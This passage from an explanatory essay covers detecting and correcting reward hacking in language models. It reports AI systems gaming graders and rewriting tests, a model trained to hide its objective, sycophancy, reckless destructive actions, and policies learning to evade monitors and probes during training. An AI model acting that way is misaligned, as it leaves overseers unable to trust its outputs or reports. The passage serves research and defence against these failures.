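Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling individual rollouts from a single model, Qwen3-8B. They collected 173,561 rollouts on programming problems, and a judge model labelled most of them according to whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as a rewritten test or a hard-coded answer. They then measured how often a detector ranked a rollout with a shortcut above one that had none on the same problem. This measure is the AUC, and random guessing scores 0.5.

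The best activation probe scored 0.987. A simple classifier that used 22 features of the finished code and tests scored 0.985, and combining the two scored 0.997. Adding the internal signals to the simple classifier cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 1.5 to 0.3 per cent. This is a real gain, but when an exploit is plainly visible in the code, the code is nearly enough to detect it.

The activations are available sooner, though. The probe already scored 0.949 three-quarters of the way through the model's final turn. The researchers worked out that point afterwards from the length of the finished turn and didn't record when each shortcut began, so the model may already have written the shortcut by then.

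The combined detector caught 99 per cent of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other rollouts. If it did equally well on a run of 76,800 rollouts in which 1 per cent used an exploit, it would flag about 760 rollouts that used an exploit and about 760 that did not. If only one rollout in 1,000 used an exploit, roughly ten in eleven flags would be false.

The choice of labels mattered more than the choice of detector. When Jiang and colleagues trained detectors only on exploits that had succeeded, the detectors recognised other successes well. But on problems where the model could edit the tests, they scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising attempts. A score of 0.13 means a detector usually ranked the shortcut below the other rollout. In the training data for these problems, only 294 of 11,003 shortcuts had succeeded, so the detectors had learned from more than 10,000 shortcuts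 labelled as harmless. A developer who collects examples by looking for high proxy rewards and low true rewards could easily mislabel failed attempts in the same way.

Detectors can also fail when the exploit changes. A classifier based on 15 features of the code's structure scored 0.988 when the model could edit the tests and nearly all shortcuts involved doing so. It scored 0.5, no better than guessing, when the tests were read-only and the model had to cheat in other ways.

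It is also doubtful whether either study examined gaming learned through reward. Jiang and colleagues told Qwen to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and in the read-only version they said that printing the expected outputs would count as success. Without such permission, the model took shortcuts about 1 per cent of the time, so the probe may partly have detected obedience. Wilhelm and colleagues trained their adapters on ready-made examples of hacking, although an appendix names GRPO as the training method. Yudelson and Ivanov's contrasting results for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning suggest that the training method can matter.

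### Watching gaming develop

Beigi and colleagues studied a policy that did learn from rewards. They used GRPO to train a Qwen coding model with 14 billion parameters on problems whose tests had three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the policy the same problems and candidate solutions and asked whether the solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might exploit them. This let them question the policy as it was at earlier stages of training, which an inspector can't do with an official. They also recorded the activations just before the model answered. Because the problems and solutions stayed the same, any change in the activations came from training.

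The researchers computed a direction for each of the three abilities by subtracting average activations, as in the median example. They then looked for the step at which each ability appeared.

| What the policy could do | Step at which it appeared in the activations | Step at which it appeared in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a solution was correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predict whether the tests would accept it | 43 | 47 |
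| Reason about how to exploit the tests | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking, which they defined as at least a quarter of rollouts in two consecutive checks, began only at step 164.

The activations gave the earliest warning, but a developer at step 22 of a first run wouldn't have had it. The researchers computed the directions at step 200, when the model was already hacking, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. Asking the questions gave nearly as much notice and doesn't require a later checkpoint. The answers also helped to predict later hacking. Among checkpoints that hacked in less than 5 per cent of rollouts, those with the highest scores on all three questions hacked in 37 per cent of rollouts twenty steps later, compared with 5 per cent for those with the lowest scores.

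Ablation provided evidence that the three directions help cause hacking. Removing all three lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points but reduced accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator only from 61 to 59 per cent. Removing a direction associated with coding success, as a control, reduced that accuracy to 44 per cent. But removing the three directions also suppressed some honest solutions that passed the flawed tests and only partly solved the problem, and increased ordinary failures. The directions probably support a general ability to work out what an evaluator accepts, which a model can use honestly or dishonestly. Beigi and colleagues therefore don't present ablation as a remedy.

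They also tested the directions on a type of exploit they had left out when building them. The scores were 0.81 to 0.86, only slightly below the usual 0.85 to 0.90. This is better evidence of generalisation than most probe studies offer. However, all the exploits targeted automated tests for code, and flattery of a human rater might look quite different inside the network.

Developers can also compare two versions of a model to decide which signals to test. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe a method that OpenAI used to study emergent misalignment. Researchers find the autoencoder features whose activity changed most after problematic fine-tuning. They then steer the model with each feature, and a judge model grades the responses. This narrows the search without labelled examples, but the judge still needs criteria for bad behaviour.

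### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew what they were looking for. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They used invented documents to teach a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models have 52 strange preferences, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these preferences and to keep its objective secret. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models liked.

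Four teams who knew nothing about this then investigated the model. Their goal was to explain its odd behaviour.

| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | An autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Autoencoder features and prefilled answers | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no autoencoders | Prefilled answers and a keyword search | 10 |
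| 4 | The model's responses only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour and looked at which features became active. One feature responded to text about the preferences of reward models, which led the researcher to the invented documents in the training data. Teams 2 and 3 used *prefilling*, in which an auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model finish it. When the beginning resembled a private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes revealed its secret.

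The table is better evidence for the value of access to the training data, even though it seems to favour access to the weights. Team 3 never used the weights, and Marks and colleagues later found that team 1 could have managed without them. A search that used a small separate model to find documents similar in meaning to the team's sentence ranked one of the incriminating documents 20th.

The autoencoder did have an advantage when the auditor had only an example of the odd behaviour. In one example, the model mentioned gold's atomic number in an answer about wedding rings. Searches based on such examples usually failed, but a feature about reward models ranked 18th out of a million by activity on that text. Features of this kind were also active on most of the markers that open the assistant's turn, whatever the user had asked about. This suggests that the autoencoder found knowledge the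 model was using, not just text on a similar subject.

Causal tests were harder to interpret. Steering with the reward-model features had large effects on the odd behaviours, but strengthening a feature sometimes made the behaviour it was supposed to promote less likely, and the researchers didn't know why.

An audit of ordinary reward hacking would probably be harder. In this experiment, about one training document in 10,000 contained the explanation. A policy that learns an exploit through thousands of small updates leaves no such document, but it may not have learned to hide anything. *When are concealment features learned*, an online analysis of a similar Anthropic model, compared checkpoints from different stages of training. Training the model to exploit preferences didn't produce features linked to deflecting questions. Those features appeared only after the model had trained against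 attempts to expose it.

### Internal evidence on frontier models

Anthropic first used tools of this kind in a pre-release assessment in 2025, for its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. By April 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it was monitoring activations across large numbers of reinforcement learning transcripts. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an independent summary of that document, the system flagged transcripts in which selected features reached the top 1 per cent of their activity. The flagged transcripts included episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. In one example, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active when the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. Researchers based that label on the texts that activated the feature, so it doesn't show that the model felt guilty.

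Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Internal signals indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. Signals related to being graded grew stronger during training and were weaker in ordinary use. Digital Applied (2026), a company that summarised the results, reports that such signals appeared in about 24 per cent of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of gaming. In about 6 per cent of episodes, the model was actively trying to exploit the grader. The written reasoning almost never mentioned it.

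These episodes make a stronger case for internal access than hard-coded answers do, because a developer can see hard-coding in the finished file, but these episodes left almost no trace in the reasoning. Anthropic also tested what the signals did by steering the model away from them in coding environments, and the main change was in how the model communicated. Digital Applied says grader awareness led to more hedging and more displays of transparency, with little effect on the code. So a signal about graders doesn't necessarily mean that the model is cheating on the task, though outsiders can't check any of these results.

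### What a clean result is worth

Team 4 failed to find a model's hidden objective in more than 70 hours of work. How much a clean result tells a developer depends on how likely the method is to find a problem that exists. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a policy has learned hidden gaming, and her audit raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of policies that haven't. A clean result lowers her estimate to 8 per cent if the audit finds 80 per cent of such problems, but only to 27 per cent if it finds 20 per cent.

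Planted exploits give a detection rate only for known kinds of gaming, and the rate for unknown kinds is much harder to estimate. All three teams with full access succeeded in Marks and colleagues' test, but a method that works 37 per cent of the time would succeed in all three attempts about one time in twenty. The teams also weren't fully independent, since the first two had started as one team.

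A model can behave well and still have learned to game its grader. Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, and Beigi and colleagues found something similar when they switched a hacking policy to an accurate reward. Its hacking rate fell from 40 to 3 per cent, but its answers to their questions still showed knowledge of how to exploit the old tests. When they brought the old tests back, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, so in this case the questions had revealed a risk that the policy's behaviour no longer showed.

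Developers' published conclusions may understate this uncertainty. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of Anthropic's conclusions about that model are more confident than its methods justify. One reason is that the evaluator models come largely from the same family as the model they assess, so they may share its blind spots. Detection rates can also become outdated, particularly if developers add a probe's output to the reward and the policy learns to evade the probe.

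## What happens when a detector becomes part of the reward?

A developer who can detect reward hacking will want to penalise it. The obvious way is to run a monitor (a model or classifier that flags suspected hacking) on every rollout and subtract reward for each flag. But the monitor's output then affects how the weights change, so Campbell's law should apply to it too, as another indicator under pressure to be corrupted. A policy can avoid the penalty by not hacking or by hacking in ways the monitor misses, and the update reinforces both.

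Government audits can become targets in much the same way. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, compared Chilean public bodies just above and just below the cut-offs that made an audit more likely. After an audit, public bodies held fewer auctions and bought more through direct contracts, although the government was promoting auctions as the more open procedure. The audit protocol had 53 possible checks for an auction but only four to seven for a direct contract, and auditors detected twice as many infractions in auctions as in comparable direct contracts. A public body could therefore improve its audit record by choosing the less open procedure, without taking any more care over its purchases.

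In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a similar problem with a model's written reasoning in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. Their monitor read the reasoning of a model learning to code and looked for signs of reward hacking. When they penalized the model for reasoning the monitor flagged, it learned to hack without making this obvious in its reasoning, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a forum post that reviews the evidence. The researchers had deliberately hidden the model's actions from the monitor to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning. Josh Levy, a commenter, argues that this made concealment the easiest response, and that a monitor that also saw the actions might have made honest work easier.

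### Real monitors and simulated ones

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested monitors that judge the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its reasoning switched off and used ten seeds per condition. In the main environment, the model solved programming problems and could replace the function that ran the tests. It earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. Without a monitor, the model was hacking by the end of all ten runs.

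The researchers then subtracted 3 points whenever a monitor flagged an answer. One monitor was an activation probe trained on examples of deception from other settings. The other was a much larger model, Qwen3 235B, which judged each answer using a general description of reward hacking. With either monitor, the model still hacked in most runs. The trained models also solved far fewer problems than a model trained with the loophole closed.

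For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the true labels. These monitors were 90, 70 or 50 per cent accurate, and their errors followed no pattern that a policy could learn. The first two matched or outperformed real monitors that were at least as accurate before training.

The expected rewards help explain this. A hack that passes the replaced tests earns 3.5 points, and a 90 per cent accurate monitor penalises it nine times in ten:

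3.5 − (0.9 × 3) = 0.8

The model solved about 35 per cent of problems honestly at the stage when hacking usually broke out. If the monitor also wrongly penalises a tenth of all honest attempts, an attempt to solve the problem earns on average

0.5 + (0.35 × 3) − (0.1 × 3) = 1.25

Trying therefore earns more reward than hacking, even though the monitor misses one hack in ten. The margin depends on the model's ability. At a solve rate of 20 per cent, both would earn 0.8. The following results come from the same calculation, keeping the solve rate at 35 per cent but using the real monitors' error rates before training.

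| Monitor | Overall accuracy | Hacks caught | Honest answers wrongly flagged | Expected reward for hacking | Expected reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Much of the judge's 86 per cent accuracy came from rarely flagging honest answers as hacks. It missed a third of hacks, so hacking earned about as much reward as trying to solve the task, even before the policy had learned anything about the judge's weaknesses.

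These error rates can't fully explain the failure, though. The simulated monitor with 70 per cent accuracy gave hacking a larger advantage than the judge did, yet it performed at least as well. The remaining difference probably comes from the pattern of errors, since a policy can learn which hacks a real judge tends to miss but can't learn to predict random errors. The judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent during training in the first three runs that used it.

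### Probes on old seeds and new ones

When the detector is a probe, training can change the activations it reads as well as the policy's answers. Wong and colleagues measured this by comparing the probe's score on the trained model's activations with its score on the original model's activations for the same answers. They call a negative difference *representation drift*, meaning that the probe gives a less suspicious score to the trained model's activations. In the runs with a probe penalty, policies first learned to hack in ways that the probe already missed, and the drift came later, when hacking was already common.

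The researchers then built a more specialised probe using hacks from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, the policy never started hacking and the average drift was zero. On seven new seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the average drift was −0.32, about as large as the −0.24 seen with the original probe. A probe that shows no drift in one run may therefore lose accuracy in another run of the same task. Building a new probe for every seed would mean doing each run twice, which Wong and colleagues consider too expensive for most commercial training.

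Drift can occur even when the policy does not hack. In one run, the researchers made the original probe so sensitive that it flagged about 60 per cent of answers at the start of training. The policy never hacked, so every flag was a false alarm, and by the end of training the probe flagged almost no answers. But the share of known hacks it caught in tests had also fallen, from 89 to 48 per cent. In Campbell's terms, the penalty had corrupted the figure without corrupting the work. A developer who looked only at the answers would have thought that the penalty had worked perfectly.

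### How much the monitor should count

Campbell's claim about degree predicts that a monitor will become less reliable the more the reward depends on it. Wong and colleagues tested this by varying the size of the penalty, the monitor's sensitivity and the way they applied its verdict. They measured the monitor's influence over the first 20 training steps, before hacking emerged, as

average of (size of the monitor's penalty ÷ all other reward)

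Among the probe runs, greater influence correlated weakly with more drift (0.24) and more strongly with less hacking (0.65). Light or infrequent penalties didn't stop hacking at all. Hacking still increased total reward despite these penalties, so the policy had no incentive to evade them.

Very strong penalties caused a different failure. When the researchers made the penalty proportional to the probe's score and doubled its weight, 40 per cent of runs ended up producing worthless answers that the probe didn't flag. The penalty was so large that avoiding it affected the reward more than solving the problem did.

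*Screening* is a gentler method that leaves flagged rollouts out of the update instead of penalising them. With probes, it eliminated drift, though some policies still hacked in ways the probe missed. With judges, it brought no benefit. Even screening with the true labels failed in four of ten runs. It removed every successful hack from the update but did not discourage those hacks as a penalty would have, and the update could still reinforce failed hacks and correct solutions that also replaced the tests.

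The number of runs also matters. *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier benchmark by the same researchers, reported no hacking in three runs of 200 steps with a probe penalty. The later study used a different probe and ten runs of 400 steps, so it doesn't directly contradict that result, but three successful runs were clearly too few to recommend probe penalties in general.

### Designs that worked better

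Monitors that look equally good before training can lead to very different results once a policy trains against them. The judge models Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 were 86 and 85 per cent accurate before training. The policy trained under Qwen's supervision solved 12.7 per cent of test problems, and the one trained under GLM's solved 19.4 per cent. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict helped Qwen but made GLM worse. Wong and colleagues suggest that developers should test how well a monitor holds up during training and choose more capable judges.

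They also lowered the threshold for flagging an answer, which caught more hacks but raised more false alarms. They replaced some hard training problems with easier ones, since exploits gain less where honest attempts often succeed. When they used probes, they switched from penalizing flagged answers to screening them.

They tried these changes in two other environments. In one, the policy answered medical questions from patients whose suggested diagnosis was wrong half the time. It earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a mistaken patient. In the other, it wrote short biographies under a reward that gave too much weight to detail, and it learned to invent facts. The table shows how the monitors changed the rate of hacking compared with having no monitor.

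| Environment | Monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Probe | No reduction | 22 points lower |
| Medical questions | Judge | Some reduction | 23 points lower |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | 9 points lower |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | 86 points lower |

In the medical environment, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of accuracy. The improved judge also suppressed hacking in the biographies, but the reference text supported only 32 per cent of the policy's claims, compared with 49 per cent when the researchers gave detail its proper weight in the reward. The judge stopped the worst behaviour but did not correct the reward. The biography probe did badly because it detected only about 30 per cent of the hacks that emerged in training.

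These results come from one small model and loopholes that the researchers knew about. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes other experiments that also suggest the outcome depends on the monitor's quality. In a study by the research group FAR, models trained by reinforcement learning against a lie detector lied more than 85 per cent of the time if the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies, and less than 25 per cent of the time if it caught more than about 80 per cent. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded a model for hiding flaws in code. The model learned to get past a monitor of its code or a monitor of its reasoning, but when it was trained against both at once, its reasoning no longer helped it.

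### Keeping a monitor out of training

A monitor that never affects the reward is not subject to this pressure. Koretz and colleagues could use a second test to expose inflated test scores because schools had nothing to gain from doing well on it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) makes a similar case for testing models only after training.

Suppose only 10 per cent of a developer's ideas for training would produce an aligned model. She has a test that 90 per cent of aligned models pass and 90 per cent of misaligned models fail. If she trains 100 models without using the test in training, 9 of the 10 aligned models will pass it, and so will 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If she instead penalises failure during training, and a model can easily change enough to pass without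 becoming aligned, nearly every model will pass. A model that passes then has only about a 10 per cent chance of being aligned.

The better odds require more training, because only 18 of the 100 models pass and the developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does. The calculation assumes that her ideas succeed or fail independently. A commenter objects that they may mostly work or mostly fail together, in which case trying another idea adds little. MacDermott accepts that the method is weak when aligned models are rare and the test is poor.

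A held-out monitor also needs different weaknesses from the one used in training. Wong and colleagues trained policies against Qwen3 235B, then showed the policies' answers to three judges that had not been used in training. Those judges' accuracy had fallen by 30 to 34 per cent, not much less than Qwen's. The researchers caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have stayed accurate. Still, a developer who holds out a second language model with a similar prompt may gain little independence.

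A monitor that uses a different kind of evidence might be safer. In an exchange quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Bronson Schoen argues that developers who train on behaviour can still check a model's reasoning, and those who train on reasoning can still check its internal signals. If they train on the internal signals too, they may have nothing reliable left to check. Neel Nanda replies that there are many ways to read those signals, and that training against one probe may leave others working. He expects that developers could probably build a new probe after training against a fixed one. He is more worried about retraining the probe repeatedly during the run, because that could teach the model to make its internal signals hard for any probe to read.

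The main drawback of keeping a monitor out of the reward is that the developer can't directly penalise what it finds. If the monitor reveals a new exploit and she subtracts points for each flag, she has made it part of the reward. She can instead repair the loophole, or draw a general principle from the case and train the model on that. These responses still use some of the monitor's information, so if she keeps adjusting the training until the monitor stops raising flags, she may select a model whose hacks it misses. MacDermott thinks this is a much smaller problem than training on the monitor directly.

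*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment, and that some are more useful in training than held back for a final test. Developers can also limit reward hacking without putting a detector in the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports a method that limits how far training can change the probabilities the model assigns to the text of the prompt, but not how far it can change the model's answers. On three tasks, the method kept hacking below 3 per cent, compared with up to 100 per cent under standard training.

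## How far do checkpoints, reruns and retraining correct gaming?

A developer can reload weights saved before the policy learned to game its reward. The restored policy retains nothing of the exploit, but the developer still knows about it and can close the loophole before training resumes. A school district that replaced its test in 1987 could not erase its teachers' experience of preparing children for tests, and within three years scores on the new test had climbed back to about where the old ones had been.

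Once someone notices gaming, it is much easier to correct in a training run than in an institution. The advantage shrinks if nobody notices the gaming until after release, or if the model is so large that its developer can afford to train it only once.

### Four kinds of correction

Suppose a policy practising the median task has learned by step 200 to overwrite the test file. The developer could reload the checkpoint from step 100, when the policy still tried to repair the function. That removes the habit, but if the policy can still edit the file, it will probably learn the habit again under the same reward. She could also make the file read-only before repeating the training. To test whether the read-only file made the difference, she could train two copies from step 100, one with a read-only file and one with an editable file. Instead of reloading, she could keep the policy from step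 200 and reward honest repairs until the overwriting stops.

| Tool | Closest institutional counterpart | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Abolishing a target, though staff remember how they met it | Close the loophole, or undo harm outside the training run |
| Repair the environment and train again | Amending a rule or replacing a test | Close loopholes that nobody has found |
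| Rerun from the same start with one change | A randomised trial, or a comparison with a neighbouring country | Correct anything by itself, or show what would happen with another model |
| Train further to remove the behaviour | Retraining or disciplining staff | Show that the model has lost an ability and hasn't merely stopped using it |

Checkpoint choice matters because a policy can learn how to exploit a test long before it does so regularly. In Beigi and colleagues' coding run, returning to a checkpoint from just before sustained hacking began would have removed the habit but left the policy able to hack. Their policy also quickly returned to hacking when the old tests were restored after further training, which shows that retraining can leave that ability in place too.

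### Why a rerun can identify a cause

The effect of a school reform on gaming is

effect = gaming with the reform − gaming without it

for the same schools in the same years. Only one of these two quantities ever exists, which is why Bevan and Hood had to compare England with its neighbours. A developer can produce both. She loads the same checkpoint twice, changes one thing and trains both copies. The starting weights are identical, so she needn't worry about whether the two groups were comparable to begin with.

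She does need to account for luck, because rollouts are random and one run may come across an exploit much earlier than another. Using the same seed for both copies doesn't solve this. Once the change has altered a single update, the two policies produce different rollouts, which make later updates differ too.

The remedy is to train each version with several seeds and compare the averages. If the onset of gaming varies between runs with a standard deviation of s steps, and each version has n runs, the standard error of the difference is

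s × √(2 ÷ n)

Suppose the onset of gaming has a standard deviation of 30 steps across seeds, and a repair delays it by 40 steps. With one run of each version, the standard error of the difference is 42 steps, so the delay could easily be chance. With ten runs of each, the standard error falls to 13 steps, about a third of the delay. Rerunning with new seeds also helps identify repairs that work only on the runs used to develop them. For example, one activation probe showed no drift on its original seeds but showed drift on new ones.

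Anthropic says it trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the first with early alignment environments and the second without them but with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable. The comparison couldn't show whether the difference in alignment was real or, if it was, which change had caused it, since the versions differed in more than one way.

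Both branches in the later experiment started from one checkpoint, and the copy of Mythos 5 trained with more of these environments showed less biased reasoning. But Anthropic apparently trained each branch only once. It tested the resulting models in 12 scenarios, five times each, which measures how much a finished model's behaviour varies but not how much results vary between training runs.

### Forecasting gaming from small runs

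Training even small models repeatedly takes a lot of computing. In October 2026 Deng and colleagues reported trying to replace some training runs with a simulation called SimHack. To build and test it, they did 325 reinforcement learning runs with over 19.3 million rollouts. This took about 9,000 hours of A100 GPU time, or roughly 28 hours per run.

Deng and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems. In 305 runs, the policy could write its own version of the function that tested its code. In another 20 runs, it could earn full reward by hard-coding the examples in the prompt. The runs covered 33 recipes, each a combination of a starting model, an order of problems and settings such as the learning rate. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hacked. A policy that hacked more often before training did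 not always reach onset sooner, so developers can't forecast onset from the starting policy's behaviour alone.

SimHack ignores the model's billions of weights and tracks only its behaviour. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack or some other failure. At each step, it draws imaginary rollouts from these probabilities and compares their rewards with one another, as GRPO does. It then adjusts an *offset*, which records how far training has moved the log-odds of a behaviour on that problem. Leaving out a smoothing term, the adjustment is

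new offset = old offset + η × (A × old offset + b)

where η is the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens the movement so far, and b adds a push from the latest rollouts, including those on other problems. SimHack learns from a few real runs how the rollouts determine A and b. If a problem starts with one hack for every 99 other failures, the two become equally common when the offset for hacking is ln 99, about 4.6, higher than the offset for other failures.

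In the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe, then used it to predict onset for the larger model under eight recipes. They also trained the larger model ten times under each recipe. They repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two random halves, using one as the reference answer and the other as an estimate to compare with SimHack's.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
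|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss when predicting early onsets (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Rank correlation across the eight recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The SimHack simulation had a lower error than five real training runs, but this mostly shows how noisy five runs are. When one half of the ten runs has an early median onset, the other half tends to have a late one, so a guess in the middle would have roughly half the error of the five-run estimate. SimHack did about that well, which is close to the best result the test allowed. Both methods had no error on one recipe with a low learning rate, probably because no run reached onset and the researchers then recorded the last step. Without that recipe, the errors would be 12.9 per cent for SimHack and 26.9 per cent for the five-run estimate.

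SimHack had almost no advantage in predicting the step by which the fastest fifth of runs had begun to hack. A cautious developer would care most about that step, because she wants to stop before an unlucky run starts to hack.

Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to choose the order of the training problems. They simulated many orders, picked four promising hand-designed ones, and trained real models on them. On average, these runs lasted 96.6 per cent longer before hacking dominated than runs with four ordinary orders. Before that point, the models also solved a relative 4.7 per cent more problems honestly. One of the ordinary orders put the easiest problems first and led to early hacking, so the gain over the best ordinary order would be smaller. Putting easy problems first may be risky because it leaves the hard ones to the end, when honest successes are rare and compete less with exploits.

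The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model. But SimHack also needed starting probabilities for the larger model, which the researchers estimated by sampling 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or about a million answers. That is roughly as many as the larger model produces in 20 training runs. Sampling takes less compute than training, and the same answers can be reused for every recipe that starts from the same model, so SimHack saves the most compute when a developer has many recipes to compare.

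The method also depends on recognising every hack in the reference runs, so it can't forecast an exploit that nobody knows about. A better order of problems delays gaming but leaves the loophole open, so the developer must still repair it or stop training in time.

### Two rollbacks

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company rolled back a production run of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. This habit had spread from other training environments that did mention one. The model also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared, and changed the environments before it continued.

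The rollback set Anthropic back only three days because it noticed the problem during training. It had been slower to detect reward hacking in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, noticing it only late in training. A rollback discards more useful learning the longer a habit goes unnoticed.

OpenAI noticed a similar problem only after release. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version,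 which took about 24 hours.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not report rerunning the training with one change removed at a time, which could have shown how much each contributed.

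OpenAI's checks before release failed because they relied partly on the kind of indicator it had just added to the reward, a problem Campbell would have recognised. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, but its measures of success in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

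OpenAI withdrew a faulty policy from hundreds of millions of people in a day, which few institutions could do. But restoring the old weights did not undo what users had already done on the model's advice. It also left the reward unrepaired, so OpenAI still had to change its training methods and add a test for sycophancy.

### The goblin habit

A rollback is harder when several models have inherited the same habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often, usually in metaphors, and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often. These increases didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

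Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, and OpenAI had trained its models with a reward for playful, nerdy writing. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of all responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other answers. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without creature words, and the Nerdy reward scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked. Mentioning goblins earned reward without improving the answer, so this counts as gaming, even though there is no reason to think the model planned it.

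OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training the use of creature words rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The company had used outputs from reinforcement learning in later supervised fine-tuning, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. These data could teach a new model the habit even after OpenAI had removed the reward that started it.

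In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. For Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt that suppresses these mentions but leaves the habit in the model's weights. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the mentions.

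Mentions of goblins were easy to count, and a search for the word could find them in old training data. An exploit without a distinctive word would be much harder to trace. The evidence about the cause is also indirect, because OpenAI compared outputs and followed the trend during training but did not report a rerun without the Nerdy reward.

### Automated repairs

Finding a training method that removes a bad behaviour usually takes many attempts, and AI agents can now make those attempts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten kinds of failure, including reward hacking, sycophancy and deception. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a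 method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score before trying again.

Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. The score on each was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

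According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

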